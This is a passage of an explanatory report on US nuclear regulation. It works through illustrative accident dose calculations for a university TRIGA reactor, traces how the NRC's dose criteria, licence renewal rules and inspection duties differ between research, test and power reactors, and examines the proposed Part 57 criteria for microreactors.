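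Take a 250-kilowatt TRIGA, the size of those at Reed College and Kansas State University. Suppose that it has 60 fuel elements and that the hottest produces twice the average power, or 8.3 kilowatts. These are round figures for illustration and do not come from either university's safety analysis. For iodine-131, which contributes most of the inhaled dose, the terms might be:

| Term | Value | How cautious is it? |
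|---|---|---|
| Activity in the hottest element (A) | 7.5 × 10¹² becquerels | Very: the reactor has run for weeks without a break |
| Fraction that escapes (F) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Moderately: based on tests of fairly cool TRIGA fuel |
| Dilution (χ/Q) | 0.01 seconds per cubic metre | Very: the wind is light and the person stays just behind the building |
| Breathing rate (B) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ cubic metres per second | Realistic for light activity |
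| Dose factor (K) | 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ sieverts per becquerel | A standard value for adults |

The dilution value comes from a simple model of the air behind a building. The model assumes that the building has a cross-section of 200 square metres, the wind blows at 1 metre per second, and the release mixes into half of the air that would pass through that cross-section. This gives 1 ÷ (0.5 × 200 × 1) = 0.01.

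Multiplying A by F gives a release of about 110 million becquerels. Multiplying that by the dilution and the breathing rate gives the amount the person inhales, about 390 becquerels. The dose is 3.5 millionths of a sievert, or 0.35 millirem (thousandths of a rem). Four other iodine nuclides, from iodine-132 to iodine-135, raise the total to about 0.53 millirem.

The applicant must calculate the external dose separately, because radiation from the cloud reaches people whether or not they breathe it in. For krypton, xenon and other noble gases, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts the assumption that all significant risk comes from radiation outside the body. If the cloud is treated as very large, the noble gases and iodine together add about 0.1 millirem. This brings the person's total dose to less than 0.7 millirem, which is less than the average American receives from natural background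 radiation in a day.

### Which assumptions matter

The calculated dose depends on how long the reactor runs. A university reactor that runs five hours a day, five days a week, builds up only about a sixth as much iodine-131 as one that runs continuously. The applicant may use the shorter hours in the calculation, but the licence may then limit the reactor to those hours. Assuming continuous running gives a higher calculated dose but leaves the university free to run the reactor at any time.

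Even if all 60 elements failed while the fuel was cool, the dose would be about 0.02 rem, a fiftieth of the present 1 rem criterion for research reactors.

The fraction of iodine that escapes affects the dose far more. If all the iodine in the hottest element escaped, the person would receive about 36 rem from breathing it. The calculated dose is low because the fuel itself retains more than 99.99 percent of the iodine, even after its cladding has failed.

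How much it holds back depends on temperature. General Atomics fitted its fuel tests with this formula, in which T is the fuel temperature in degrees Celsius:

F = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ + 3,600 × exp[−13,400 / (T + 273)]

The second term hardly matters at 300 degrees. But F rises to about 0.0008 at 600 degrees, some 50 times its value at 300, and to about 0.014 at 800 degrees, some 900 times. At 800 degrees, the inhaled dose in the example would rise from half a millirem to almost 0.5 rem. An applicant who assumes cool fuel must therefore be sure that the fuel is not hot when the accident begins and that the accident does not heat it up.

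Pacific Northwest Laboratory analysed TRIGA reactors as a group in *Credible accident analyses for TRIGA and TRIGA-fueled reactors* and found that only a fuel-handling accident appeared able to expose people off the site. It calculated that the accident would give them at most 1 millirem to the whole body from noble gases and 1.2 rem to the thyroid from iodine, using assumptions it called highly conservative.

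The thyroid figure is much higher than the result for the 250-kilowatt reactor partly because it measures a different kind of dose. The thyroid concentrates iodine, so it receives a much larger dose than the rest of the body. American rules multiply a thyroid dose by 0.03 when adding it to the total effective dose, so 1.2 rem to the thyroid adds 0.036 rem. The thyroid dose in the 250-kilowatt example is about 0.017 rem, around 70 times lower than the laboratory's upper figure. Despite this difference, both analyses of this kind of accident show a tolerable result.

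In the experience of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), applicants for small reactors are more often too cautious than too optimistic. The NRC asks for methods that are "conservative but physically realistic" and notes that some applicants have overstated doses by large factors. An overstated dose does no harm if it still meets the requirements easily, but it can impose needless operating limits on the owner. It can also hide a mistake elsewhere in the calculation.

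The NRC wants applicants to calculate doses for the most exposed person, for the nearest permanent home and for places of special interest, such as a classroom or a dormitory. It also cautions them about combining a model of a small cloud inside a building with one of an effectively infinite cloud outside. Applicants need to justify the combination itself, even though each model may be reasonable alone.

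### How much dose is tolerable

For decades the NRC judged research reactor accidents by the dose limits for ordinary operation. Before 1994 it generally accepted accident doses to the public below 0.5 rem to the whole body and 3 rem to the thyroid. In 1991 it cut the annual public limit for all its licensees to 0.1 rem, effective in 1994, and began comparing research reactor accidents with the new figure, which made the accident test five times stricter as a side effect.

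An annual dose limit is an odd standard for an accident that should never happen, because a dose people could receive every year calls for more caution than one they might receive once, if at all. An appeal board of the Atomic Energy Commission made a similar point in 1972, in a case about Columbia University's reactor. It found the limits for normal operation "unduly restrictive" as accident criteria for research reactors, when the annual limit was still 0.5 rem.

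Another 52 years passed before the NRC wrote a separate criterion into its regulations. In practice, its reviewers accepted several very cautious analyses with results above the everyday limit. The NRC's *Non-Power Reactor (NPR) License Renewal Rulemaking* (2012) listed a formal criterion for research reactors as one of several options, although NRC staff said they would need to do more research first. The agency proposed a criterion of 1 rem in 2017 and adopted it in December 2024.

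The criteria differ in where the exposed person stands and for how long, as well as in the size of the dose:

| Reactor | Accident dose | Place and time |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor, 1994 to January 2025 | 0.1 rem TEDE | A member of the public; borrowed from the annual limit |
| Research reactor, now | 1 rem TEDE | Anyone in the unrestricted area, for the whole accident |
| Test reactor | 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid | At the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours, and at the outer edge of the low population zone while the cloud passes |
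| Power reactor, applications since 1997 | 25 rem TEDE | At the edge of the exclusion area for any two-hour period, and at the outer edge of the low population zone while the cloud passes |

The unrestricted area is anywhere the operator does not control access for radiation protection. On a campus, it may begin at the door of the reactor building. The exclusion area is the land around a reactor from which the operator has the authority to remove people. The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area and has few enough residents that the authorities could protect them in a serious accident.

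Engineers use these dose criteria to decide whether a design has enough barriers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not consider any of them an acceptable dose for people to receive. It added a footnote to the 2024 rule explaining that 1 rem is not a dose limit, and it has long described the 25 rem figure as a reference value for judging sites against very unlikely accidents.

The 1 rem figure has a better basis than the one it replaced, because the Environmental Protection Agency recommends no sheltering or evacuation below that dose. People living near a research reactor that meets the criterion should therefore never have to leave. But officials might also take no action while people received, say, 0.8 rem, eight times the annual public limit.

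### Simpler proof for a lower dose

Owners of research reactors must show a much lower accident dose, and in return they can use a simpler analysis and build on a campus. Test and power reactors must follow the siting rules in Part 100 of the NRC's regulations. Research reactors have no siting regulations of their own, and NRC staff use NUREG-1537 instead.

The two criteria differ by more than the doses of 1 rem and 25 rem suggest, because they apply at different distances from the reactor. Suppose the air dilutes a release ten times more by the edge of a power station's exclusion area than just outside a campus building. A release that gave a student outside the building 1 rem would then give someone at the edge of the exclusion area 0.1 rem, so the power station could release about 250 times as much before reaching its 25 rem criterion. The actual ratio depends on the site, the weather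 and the timing, since the power station's test at that boundary covers only two hours.

An applicant for a power reactor also calculates the dose from an assumed release. For siting, the applicant assumes that much of the core melts and that the containment building stays intact but leaks at its expected rate. But this calculation is only one part of a much larger safety case, which includes detailed analyses of equipment failures and, for new plants, estimates of their probability. A research reactor applicant can leave out most of this because the reactor's fuel and small amount of fission products do much to limit the dose from an accident.

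A 250-kilowatt TRIGA easily meets the lower dose limit, since its calculated dose is far below 0.1 rem and even further below 1 rem. The limit matters more for larger reactors whose assumed accident involves melted fuel. An owner whose cautious calculation gives 0.4 rem would once have had to refine it or ask the NRC for flexibility, but can now submit it as it is. If the calculation gives more than 1 rem, the owner can improve the design, justify less cautious assumptions or accept the requirements for a test reactor.

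### When the bound fails

An applicant can analyse a severe release of radioactive material and still overlook another way for radiation to reach people. If the water drained from a reactor pool, the fuel might stay cool enough to remain intact, and no radioactive material would escape. But without the water as a shield, radiation from the core could shine upwards and scatter off the roof and the air towards people outside. A calculation that considers only releases from broken cladding would miss this dose.

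The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2017 draft rule covered only accidental releases of material. The final rule covers any postulated accident, including one that exposes people to direct and scattered radiation from an unshielded source inside the building. Applicants now have to compare accidents by the total dose they cause, because the one that releases the most material may not cause the highest dose.

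A new fuel is harder to license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks every applicant for the fuel's history, test results and ability to retain fission products. Most universities can cite other people's work because, according to the Commission's reviewers' guide, nearly all licensed non-power reactors use fuel that came out of a broad development and testing programme. A company with a new fuel has to produce this evidence itself, including tests at both normal and accident temperatures.

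Release figures for clad fuel cannot simply be reused for liquid fuel, which has no cladding to strip and no gap from which gas could escape. NRC staff acknowledge that they originally wrote NUREG-1537 for reactors with separate fuel elements. The *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1537, Part 2* (2012) extends it to reactors that run on uranium dissolved in water.

An applicant without release data could safely assume that all the iodine and noble gases escape, but this would be very restrictive. With the dilution and breathing rate from the TRIGA example, the dose would reach 1 rem at a reactor power of only about 200 watts. A larger reactor would need to be farther from the public, or have a building that holds back the release or convincing evidence that the fuel does. For a reactor of several megawatts, the evidence about the fuel and the building matters much more than the choice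 of accident.

Applicants can also overestimate how much radioactive material the building will hold back. The NRC's sample findings for reviewers assume that the ventilation and filters work as designed and that the reactor room holds the material for a while before releasing it. If a filter catches 99 percent of the iodine, 1 percent gets out. If 5 percent of the air leaks around that filter, about 6 percent of the iodine gets out, and the dose from it is about six times higher. The 250-kilowatt example assumes that the building holds back nothing, so such a leak would not affect its result.

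A slow leak reduces the dose much more over a short exposure than over a long one. If a room loses 1 percent of its air an hour, about 2 percent of the iodine-131 escapes in the first two hours. At 10 percent an hour, about 18 percent escapes. An error of this size in the leak rate could change a two-hour dose ninefold. Over the whole accident, about 74 percent of the iodine-131 would escape at the slower rate and 97 percent at the faster one, if none of it stuck to surfaces. Iodine-131 takes eight days to lose half its activity, so most of it would escape before it decayed, even at the slower rate.

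A research reactor's criterion covers the whole accident, so it is hard to meet just by claiming that the building leaks slowly. The applicant needs a filter, surfaces that capture iodine, or fuel that does not release it. A tighter building also keeps more radioactive material in the room with the staff, so reviewers look at the staff's dose as well as the public's.

Finally, a bound can become outdated, like the rest of a safety case. For example, if a university starts irradiating larger fuelled samples, an accident with one of them may be worse than the broken fuel element it originally analysed. The old calculation would still be correct, but it would no longer describe the worst accident at that reactor.

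## Which duties shrink at research reactors

A low accident dose lets an owner use a simpler safety analysis. Most other duties are lighter at a research reactor too. The NRC scales some by the reactor's legal class and others by its power, while security requirements depend largely on the nuclear material the owner holds. The table draws mainly on Adams, and its figures for penalties, fees and inspectors' time date from about 2015.

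| Duty | Research reactor below 2 MW | Research reactor of 2 MW or more | Test reactor | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Design Criteria | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Apply to water-cooled plants |
| Safeguards committee's review of a new reactor | Only if the Commission refers it | Only if the Commission refers it | Always | Always |
| Hearing on the construction permit | On a successful request, or if the Commission chooses | On a successful request, or if the Commission chooses | Always | Always |
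| Environmental review of a new reactor | Assessment | Assessment | Full impact statement | Full impact statement |
| Siting | NUREG-1537 guidance | NUREG-1537 guidance | Part 100 rules | Part 100 rules |
| Emergency planning | Scaled by power | Top non-power band if above 2 MW | Top non-power band if above 2 MW | Full power-plant requirements |
| Security against sabotage | Generally not a separate concern | Considered | Considered | Considered |
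| Inspection | Two-year cycle, one week on site a year | One-year cycle, two weeks on site | One-year cycle, two weeks on site | Inspectors stationed at the plant |
| Base civil penalty | $7,000 | $7,000 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| Annual fee, where the owner must pay one | $83,500 | $83,500 | $83,500 | $5,030,000 |

The last column may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed rewriting its licensing, oversight and siting rules for power plants.

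### Duties that depend on class

The exemption from the General Design Criteria leaves universities free to build very different reactors. But a reactor's accident analysis can restore a requirement that the exemption removed. Only two research reactors, at MIT and the University of California, Davis, need emergency core cooling based on their accident analyses. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, neither may run unless its operators have verified that the cooling system works.

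Requirements for expert review, hearings and environmental review depend on whether the reactor is a research reactor or a test reactor. Congress requires a hearing before the NRC permits construction of a test reactor, even if nobody objects to the project, but does not require one before the NRC issues the operating licence. For a research reactor, a member of the public who wants a hearing must show that the project could affect their interests and must raise a valid objection.

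An environmental assessment is usually shorter than an impact statement. The NRC uses it to conclude either that the project will have no significant impact or that a full statement is necessary.

These duties change abruptly at the boundary between the classes. If an applicant's calculated accident dose rose from 0.9 to 1.1 rem, the hazard would hardly change, but the project would need a committee review, a hearing, an impact statement and a site that met the Part 100 rules. A research reactor run as a business also needs an impact statement, even if its accident dose is tiny.

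### Emergency planning and security

NRC staff review emergency plans in four bands based on reactor power: up to 100 watts, above 100 watts but below 100 kilowatts, from 100 kilowatts to 2 megawatts, and above 2 megawatts. The regulations provide for a case-by-case decision on the size of each reactor's emergency planning zone, the area where the authorities plan protective action in advance.

The power bands separate the largest reactors from the smallest well, but they group most of the others together. Of the 31 reactors on Adams's list, 22 are in the band from 100 kilowatts to 2 megawatts, and only one is in the band below. The University of Utah's 100-kilowatt reactor is therefore in the same band as Rhode Island's 2-megawatt reactor, and a reviewer has to use the accident analysis to distinguish between them.

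Reactor security has to guard against theft of enriched uranium for a weapon and sabotage intended to spread fission products. According to the NRC's slides on minimum regulation, the agency's theft rules are stricter for certain types and larger amounts of nuclear material, and its staff consider sabotage at reactors of 2 megawatts or more.

A low-power reactor can be a more attractive target for theft than a high-power one. Fuel from a reactor that runs at high power becomes so radioactive that anyone carrying it without shielding could receive a dangerous dose. NRC staff call this self-protection and consider it when they set security requirements. Fuel from a reactor of a few watts has little self-protection. A small reactor with highly enriched uranium could therefore need more protection against theft than a larger one with low-enriched uranium, even though its worst accident would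 be milder. The NRC has reduced this danger by having owners convert their reactors to low-enriched fuel, which is less useful for making a bomb and does not require a cut in power.

Security duties can also grow without any change to the reactor. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC obtained commitments to extra security measures from the owners of research and test reactors that had fuel. It obtained these between 2002 and 2004, and assessed possible theft and sabotage at the sites between 2003 and 2006. The NRC's rules for protecting digital equipment at power stations still did not apply to research reactors when its staff gave their 2017 presentation.

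### Inspection and money

In December 2025, the NRC still used the 2-megawatt threshold to schedule inspections. A permanently closed reactor awaiting dismantling gets a shorter round of inspections every three years. Inspectors cover similar subjects at large and small reactors, including operator training, maintenance, experiments and emergency plans, but they usually read more records at the larger ones.

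Over a two-year period in about 2015, an inspector would have spent four weeks at the University of Missouri's 10-megawatt reactor and two weeks at the 5-watt reactor in Pocatello. Missouri's reactor is 2 million times as powerful but got only twice the inspection time. Part of the reason is surely that even a very small facility takes several days to inspect. The larger reactors may also have got too little attention, a concern that the 2021 accident at NIST strengthened.

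Required insurance cover also rises slowly with power. When Adams wrote, research reactor owners who had to carry insurance needed $1 million of cover for reactors up to 10 kilowatts, $1.5 million up to 1 megawatt and $2.5 million up to 10 megawatts.

The base penalty for a violation was 20 times as high for a power station as for a research reactor, and the annual fee was about 60 times as high. The difference in penalties may reflect what owners can afford as well as the hazard, since a $140,000 penalty would hurt a small university laboratory far more than a utility.

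The University of Missouri's reactor shows how these measures combine. It has the same inspection cycle as NIST's test reactor and falls in the same emergency planning band, and its owner must consider sabotage. But because it is a research reactor, its owner would have faced the same base penalty as the owner of the Pocatello reactor, and a new reactor like it would not need a mandatory hearing. A single set of tiers would be easier for owners to follow, but the mixture makes sense because a hearing, a guard and an evacuation plan protect against different things.

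### How licence renewal became too heavy

Of all the duties, licence renewal was the one the NRC scaled least well to risk. Until the mid-1970s, renewing a research reactor's licence was mainly paperwork. In 1975 or 1976 (the NRC's own accounts differ), the agency decided that each renewal needed essentially the same review as a new licence. Power stations later got a renewal review focused mainly on ageing equipment, so a university with a very small reactor faced a broader review than a utility did.

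After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC suspended research reactor renewals for several years. It then issued many 20-year renewals in a short time, relying mostly on generic evaluations. Those renewals began to expire in the late 1990s, at the same time as the original 40-year licences. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC postponed its review of many of the new applications so that it could work on security, and the conversion of reactors to low-enriched fuel took up more of its staff's time.

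If an owner applied for renewal at least 30 days before a reactor's licence expired, the old licence stayed in force and the reactor could keep running until the NRC decided. The NRC could not properly check an application in 30 days, so it accepted incomplete ones and asked for the missing information later. Several reactors ran for many years past the expiry dates on their licences.

In April 2008 the Commission told its staff to find a more efficient process, and that October the staff offered five ideas. They could review only what had changed since the last renewal, grade the review by risk, approve a generic analysis for each common design, approve generic information about sites, or give licences very long or unlimited terms. In March 2009 the Commission chose a graded review that also drew on the first idea. It wanted the waiting applications finished within 18 months.

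The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began shorter reviews of reactors below 2 megawatts in October 2009, except where the owner wanted to increase the reactor's power. Reviewers concentrated on the reactor's design and operation, its accident analysis and its technical specifications, and they could rely on earlier NRC decisions. In its 2012 study of license renewals, the NRC counted 26 facilities below 2 megawatts, so most owners benefited.

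The study attributed part of the remaining problems to the lack of regular updates to safety analysis reports. In comments that the NRC compiled, the University of Florida's reactor staff challenged some of the evidence, asking for objective support for the claim that most owners could not produce the documents behind their licences, including design calculations. In 2024 the NRC said, more mildly, that "some" of the safety reports submitted for renewal did not adequately reflect the current basis for the licence.

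### Licences without an end date

The NRC took far longer to make the permanent change. In June 2019 its executive director, Doane, asked the commissioners to approve a final draft (*Final Rule*, 2019). They approved it on 4 September 2024 (Nuclear News, *NRC to amend licensing rules for research reactors and other nonpower facilities*, 2024). The agency published the rule on 30 December 2024, more than 16 years after the Commission had asked for a quicker process.

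The rule removes fixed licence terms for non-commercial research reactors and for facilities used in medical therapy. An owner that has already renewed its licence under NUREG-1537 does not have to renew again, but any other owner must do so one last time to keep operating beyond its current term. The NRC changed existing licences by an order, which appears in Justia's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission February 12, 2025* (2025).

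Test reactors and commercial non-power facilities keep fixed terms of up to 40 years. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC updates non-power reactor licensing* lists these as NIST's reactor, the Hermes test reactor that Kairos Power is building in Tennessee, and a medical isotope plant that SHINE is building in Wisconsin. Owners who want to keep running during the renewal review must now apply at least two years before their licence expires. They no longer have to submit proof of financial fitness at renewal, because the NRC found that it contributed little to its safety decision.

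Owners of research reactors must update their safety analysis reports at least every five years instead of renewing their licenses. Each update must include all changes up to six months before the owner submits it. The NRC staggered the first deadlines over five years and asked owners with the most recently renewed licenses to submit first, since their reports should need the least work.

The Commission gave three reasons for trusting this arrangement. Research reactors have small stocks of fission products and low accident doses. Their aging also raises few safety concerns. The main two are the fuel cladding, which owners inspect, and the instruments, whose failure shuts the reactor down automatically. Finally, their designs change slowly. Together, the owners request about five licence amendments a year, and each owner evaluates about five smaller changes a year that need no NRC approval.

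The argument about ageing is fairly strong for familiar pool-type reactors, where about 60 years of operation support it. But the NRC learned part of this from 40 years of renewal reviews, which it was ending. In future, the NRC will depend on inspections, owners' annual reports and the five-yearly updates to notice new problems.

An update also requires less of the owner than a renewal did. The owner must record changes but does not have to repeat old analyses just because better methods exist. At renewal, the owner had to justify continued operation, whereas a reactor whose licence has no end date keeps running unless the NRC finds a reason to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The public also loses a regular chance to object. People can still contest an amendment or petition the NRC to take action, but with five amendments a year across about 30 facilities, each facility averages roughly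 one every six years.

The 2024 rule is less demanding than the arrangement NRC staff outlined in 2008. They suggested updates perhaps every two years and closer inspection of maintenance, testing and changes to the facility. Options in the 2012 study included pairing unlimited licences with periodic safety reviews or a stronger inspection programme. The 2024 rule relies on the existing inspections instead.

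Universities save a modest amount of money. The NRC expects the average facility to save between $78,000 and $166,000 over 20 years, or about $4,000 to $8,000 a year. The agency expects to save $12 million over the same period, more than twice the $5.5 million for all owners combined. Avoiding another renewal application may matter more than the money to a laboratory with one part-time employee.

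### What owners and commissioners said

The NRC received only 16 submissions on its 2017 proposal, nine from reactor operators, companies and the operators' association, and seven from individuals. None came from an environmental or anti-nuclear group, so the comments are better evidence of what owners wanted than of how well the rule would withstand determined opposition.

Most of the disagreement was about how much relief to give. One commenter called unlimited licences with regular updates "a good compromise". The operators' association wanted to let each owner choose between an unlimited licence and the old 20-year renewals. The NRC refused, because an owner that chose renewal without updates could again let its safety report go out of date. Oregon State University asked for more time to prepare the first update, and the NRC agreed to consider each owner's circumstances.

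NIST had the strongest complaint, because the reform would add to its work. It would still have to renew its test reactor's licence, and it would also have to update its safety report every five years. NIST, the operators' association and the University of Missouri asked the NRC to use risk to decide which reactors could have licences with no expiry date, and to make test reactors eligible. The NRC kept fixed terms for test reactors, saying they could pose higher radiological risks. However, the new dose-based definition might let the owner of a test reactor with a low calculated dose avoid the fixed term.

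The commissioners who commented on the final draft supported it. In *Chair Hanson's Comments on SECY-19-0062*, Hanson (2022) argued that more frequent updates would improve owners' knowledge of their reactors and make NRC oversight more effective.

*Comments of Chairman Kristine L. Svinicki on SECY-19-0062* pointed to a gap in the treatment of commercial non-power facilities. Congress's instruction to use minimum regulation does not cover them. In practice, the backfit rule, which limits the NRC's power to demand changes to a facility it has already licensed, did not cover them either. A commercial isotope plant could therefore have less protection against new demands than either a university reactor or a power station. Svinicki proposed stating in the final rule's notice that the backfit rule covered these facilities, but the NRC left the question to a later interpretation.

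### Hearings and expert review in 2026

Three procedural rules from 2026 matter more for test reactors and commercial facilities than for ordinary research reactors. The first, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), took effect on 15 May. Previously, the officer in charge of a mandatory hearing had to make specific environmental findings, including whether the project's benefits justified its costs. The NRC dropped this requirement because the law does not require such findings. A new test reactor still needs a hearing, but the NRC can hold it earlier so that it does not delay the permit.

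In November the NRC also set faster schedules for contested hearings, where someone has raised a valid objection. The change applies to proceedings it announces from 3 December 2026. According to the National Law Review, licence renewals and amendments will generally follow a schedule that the NRC expects to take about 11 to 13.5 months. An objector must name the legal requirement at issue and say whether the application is inadequate or leaves something out. These rules are most likely to affect a neighbour of a research reactor when the owner seeks an amendment, though they could also affect a neighbour of NIST's reactor at renewal.

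The NRC published its rule on the safeguards committee on 17 November 2026. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. Under the rule, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, and the Commission will no longer have to send it renewal applications but may still ask for a review.

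The new rule would change little for non-commercial research reactors, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would still review new test reactors. But NIST could renew its test reactor's licence without the committee's advice. In 2024, when the NRC explained why test reactor licences should keep fixed terms, it listed the committee's review among the extra requirements for renewing them. The new rule would end the mandatory review for renewals but keep the fixed terms.

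## Deciding which microreactors qualify for a lighter regime

Microreactor developers want to sell electricity or heat, so they need commercial licences and do not qualify for the minimum regulation that Congress intended for research. Yet some of their reactors would be no more powerful than a university's. Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's new Office of Advanced Reactors, called their risk profile "closer to the current fleet of research and test reactors", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*. The NRC drew on its research-reactor practice when it drafted Part 57, its proposed commercial licensing rule for these reactors.

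The entry criteria in the NRC's proposed Part 57 could still change, because the agency had not issued a final rule by 1 December 2026. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). In March 2026, officials said they were on target for the final deadline of 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). But the NRC did not publish the Part 57 proposal until 1 May, more than two months late, and it took comments until 15 June. By September, it planned to publish the final rule on 26 January 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

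### From a staff paper to a proposed rule

NRC staff began working on microreactor policy in 2020 and sent the commissioners a first paper that October. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists two later papers, one from February 2024 on loading fuel and testing reactors in a factory, and one from July 2025 on licensing further copies of a design the NRC had already approved. The commissioners took 16 months to answer the factory paper and four months for the one on copies, and both answers came after the executive order.

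Congress had meanwhile told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to develop "risk-informed and performance-based" ways to license microreactors. A risk-informed rule takes account of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Under a performance-based rule, the regulator sets the required result and the applicant chooses how to reach it. Congress gave the NRC until July 2027 and let it use its existing rules, a broader rule it was already writing, or a new one. Publication in January would miss the President's deadline but meet the one in the statute.

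The executive order directed the NRC to set up a process for licensing microreactors in large numbers and to consider general licences, which let anyone who meets the stated conditions go ahead without an individual licence. Some companies also wanted the NRC to take certain reactors out of the legal category that requires a reactor licence.

The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) explains why the agency neither offered general licences for whole reactors nor excluded some reactors from licensing altogether. The Atomic Energy Act permits general licences only for important component parts. The NRC decided against exclusions because any reactor needs enough nuclear material to raise security concerns, and a badly controlled chain reaction can raise temperature, pressure and radiation very quickly. It cited its experience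 with research reactors of only a few watts. Each commercial reactor would still need an operating licence, however small its risk.

### Why the NRC wrote a separate rule

The non-power rules were the closest match for microreactors. The NRC expects microreactors to resemble research reactors in many ways, including fuel that helps to stabilise the reactor and a large capacity to absorb heat. Research reactors already run in both crowded and remote places. Several companies and other groups had argued that a microreactor with a low accident dose should get a similar licensing process. But the NRC had revised the non-power rules in 2024 mainly to simplify licence renewal, and it did not think they could serve as a complete system for licensing commercial reactors in large numbers.

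The NRC also had three sets of rules for commercial reactors. It wrote the commercial requirements in Part 50 for large water-cooled plants. Part 52 offers a combined licence, but the owner must then pass inspections and tests that the NRC approved in advance. The NRC designed these checks for water-cooled plants too, and a hearing on whether a plant has passed them could delay its start.

Part 53, which the NRC published as a final rule on 30 March 2026, is harder to rule out because the agency says that applicants can use it for any type of reactor. The NRC chose not to rely on it here, reasoning that a rule that must also work for large, complex plants needs more analysis than a simple reactor may warrant.

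The main burden is probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a plant could fail, estimate how likely each is and work out the consequences. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that this assessment is central to Part 53, where applicants use it to decide which equipment matters for safety and to plan for emergencies and security. The NRC expects it to cover equipment failures, outside hazards, unfamiliar fuels and the effects of several reactors on one another. The cost of the assessment does not shrink in proportion to the reactor, and a company selling 1-megawatt units has little revenue per unit to pay for it.

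Under Part 57, an applicant whose design met the entry criteria could use a simpler accident analysis to show that the reactor is low-risk. An applicant whose design did not meet the criteria could still apply under the other rules.

### The 1 rem test

An applicant must first show that a serious accident would give a member of the public less than 1 rem TEDE, the figure that now separates research reactors from test reactors. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes this as a dose at the site boundary, but the NRC requires the applicant to assume that someone is at the point in the unrestricted area with the highest cumulative dose, and that nobody shelters or leaves. For a release near the ground, that point is usually just outside the fence, but the dose from a tall stack can peak farther away.

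The word "cumulative" suggests that the person stays there for the whole accident, as in the research-reactor test. The NRC's explanation of the criterion does not mention a two-hour limit like the one for power stations. The difference matters most for a building that leaks slowly, because much of the dose would come after the first two hours.

To be cautious, the applicant must also assume that the barriers leak at the highest rate allowed, that one piece of safety equipment fails and that the weather disperses the release poorly.

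The applicant would use its own estimate of the release to decide where the site boundary goes. A company that calculated a dose of 3 rem at a fence 100 metres away could reduce the dose at the boundary by improving the reactor or by buying more land. As with research reactors, whether a microreactor qualifies therefore depends on the site as well as the design. The NRC acknowledges that even a large water-cooled power station could meet a dose criterion if its site were big enough, which is one reason it added a limit on fuel.

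### Two ways to define the accident

The applicant could calculate the dose from either a maximum hypothetical accident or a maximum credible one. The hypothetical accident is quicker to analyse but may overstate the release. For the credible accident, the applicant has to justify leaving out each event it considers physically unrealistic or excessively pessimistic, but the smaller release may allow a smaller site and mean that fewer components have to meet the strictest standards.

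The NRC accepts that two identical reactors could end up with different site boundaries and safety classifications because their owners had chosen different methods. Suppose that one company assumes the failure of every barrier outside the fuel and calculates 5 rem at 100 metres. Another company with the same reactor shows that one of those barriers would survive any credible accident, and calculates 0.8 rem at the same distance. The second company can put its fence at 100 metres. If the dose falls in proportion to distance to the power of 1.5, the first company needs a fence at:

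100 × 5^(1/1.5) ≈ 290 metres

A circular site of that size covers about 27 hectares, compared with 3 hectares for the other. Both reactors would qualify for Part 57 and would pose the same actual hazard to neighbours at any given distance. A company that wants to put reactors beside factories or in towns might be unable to sell one that needs the extra 24 hectares.

The NRC considers both results acceptable because each applicant has shown a dose below 1 rem. This reasoning is sound if the surviving barrier is as reliable as the second company claims. But owners of a new type of reactor have little operating experience from which to estimate reliability, so they would have to rely on tests, prototypes and computer models. Owners of research reactors have mostly avoided arguing about reliability by using a hypothetical accident.

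The choice of accident also makes the lighter regime less different from Part 53. The NRC wants to spare applicants an elaborate risk assessment, but an applicant that chooses the credible accident may need much of the same analysis to defend it.

### Ten tonnes of fuel

The second criterion limits the reactor to 10 tonnes of thorium, uranium and plutonium. Owners of large power stations must prepare for some accidents worse than those in their main safety analysis, for example by planning alternative ways to cool the core. The NRC proposed the fuel limit as a simpler safeguard instead of requiring a similar severe-accident analysis under Part 57, because a smaller core should contain less radioactive material and produce less decay heat.

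To find a suitable number, the NRC calculated how much fuel a range of reactors contained, using SCALE, a set of computer programs from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The newer designs produced from about 5 to 2,250 megawatts of heat and were cooled by water, gas, liquid metal or molten salt. Large water-cooled reactors contained between 71 and 154 tonnes of fuel at the start of an operating cycle. One large molten salt reactor contained about 43 tonnes, and none of the others contained more than 9.3 tonnes.

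The 10-tonne limit falls just above this last group. Its recorded basis is clearer than that of the 10-megawatt limit of 1958, but a limit of 20 or 40 tonnes would have sorted the surveyed reactors in the same way. The NRC found that designs below the limit would "likely" have passive safety features. That finding describes the designs in its survey, and a future company could build a small core without those features.

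Fuel mass is a particularly weak guide to decay heat because the same mass can run at very different powers. A large pressurised-water reactor typically produces about 38 megawatts of heat per tonne of uranium. At that rate, a core exactly at the limit would produce:

10 tonnes × 38 megawatts per tonne = 380 megawatts

If a third of that heat became electricity, the plant would generate about 127 megawatts, more than two and a half times the 50-megawatt limit for a microreactor under US law. After a year at full power, its core would still produce nearly 10 megawatts of heat one minute after shutdown.

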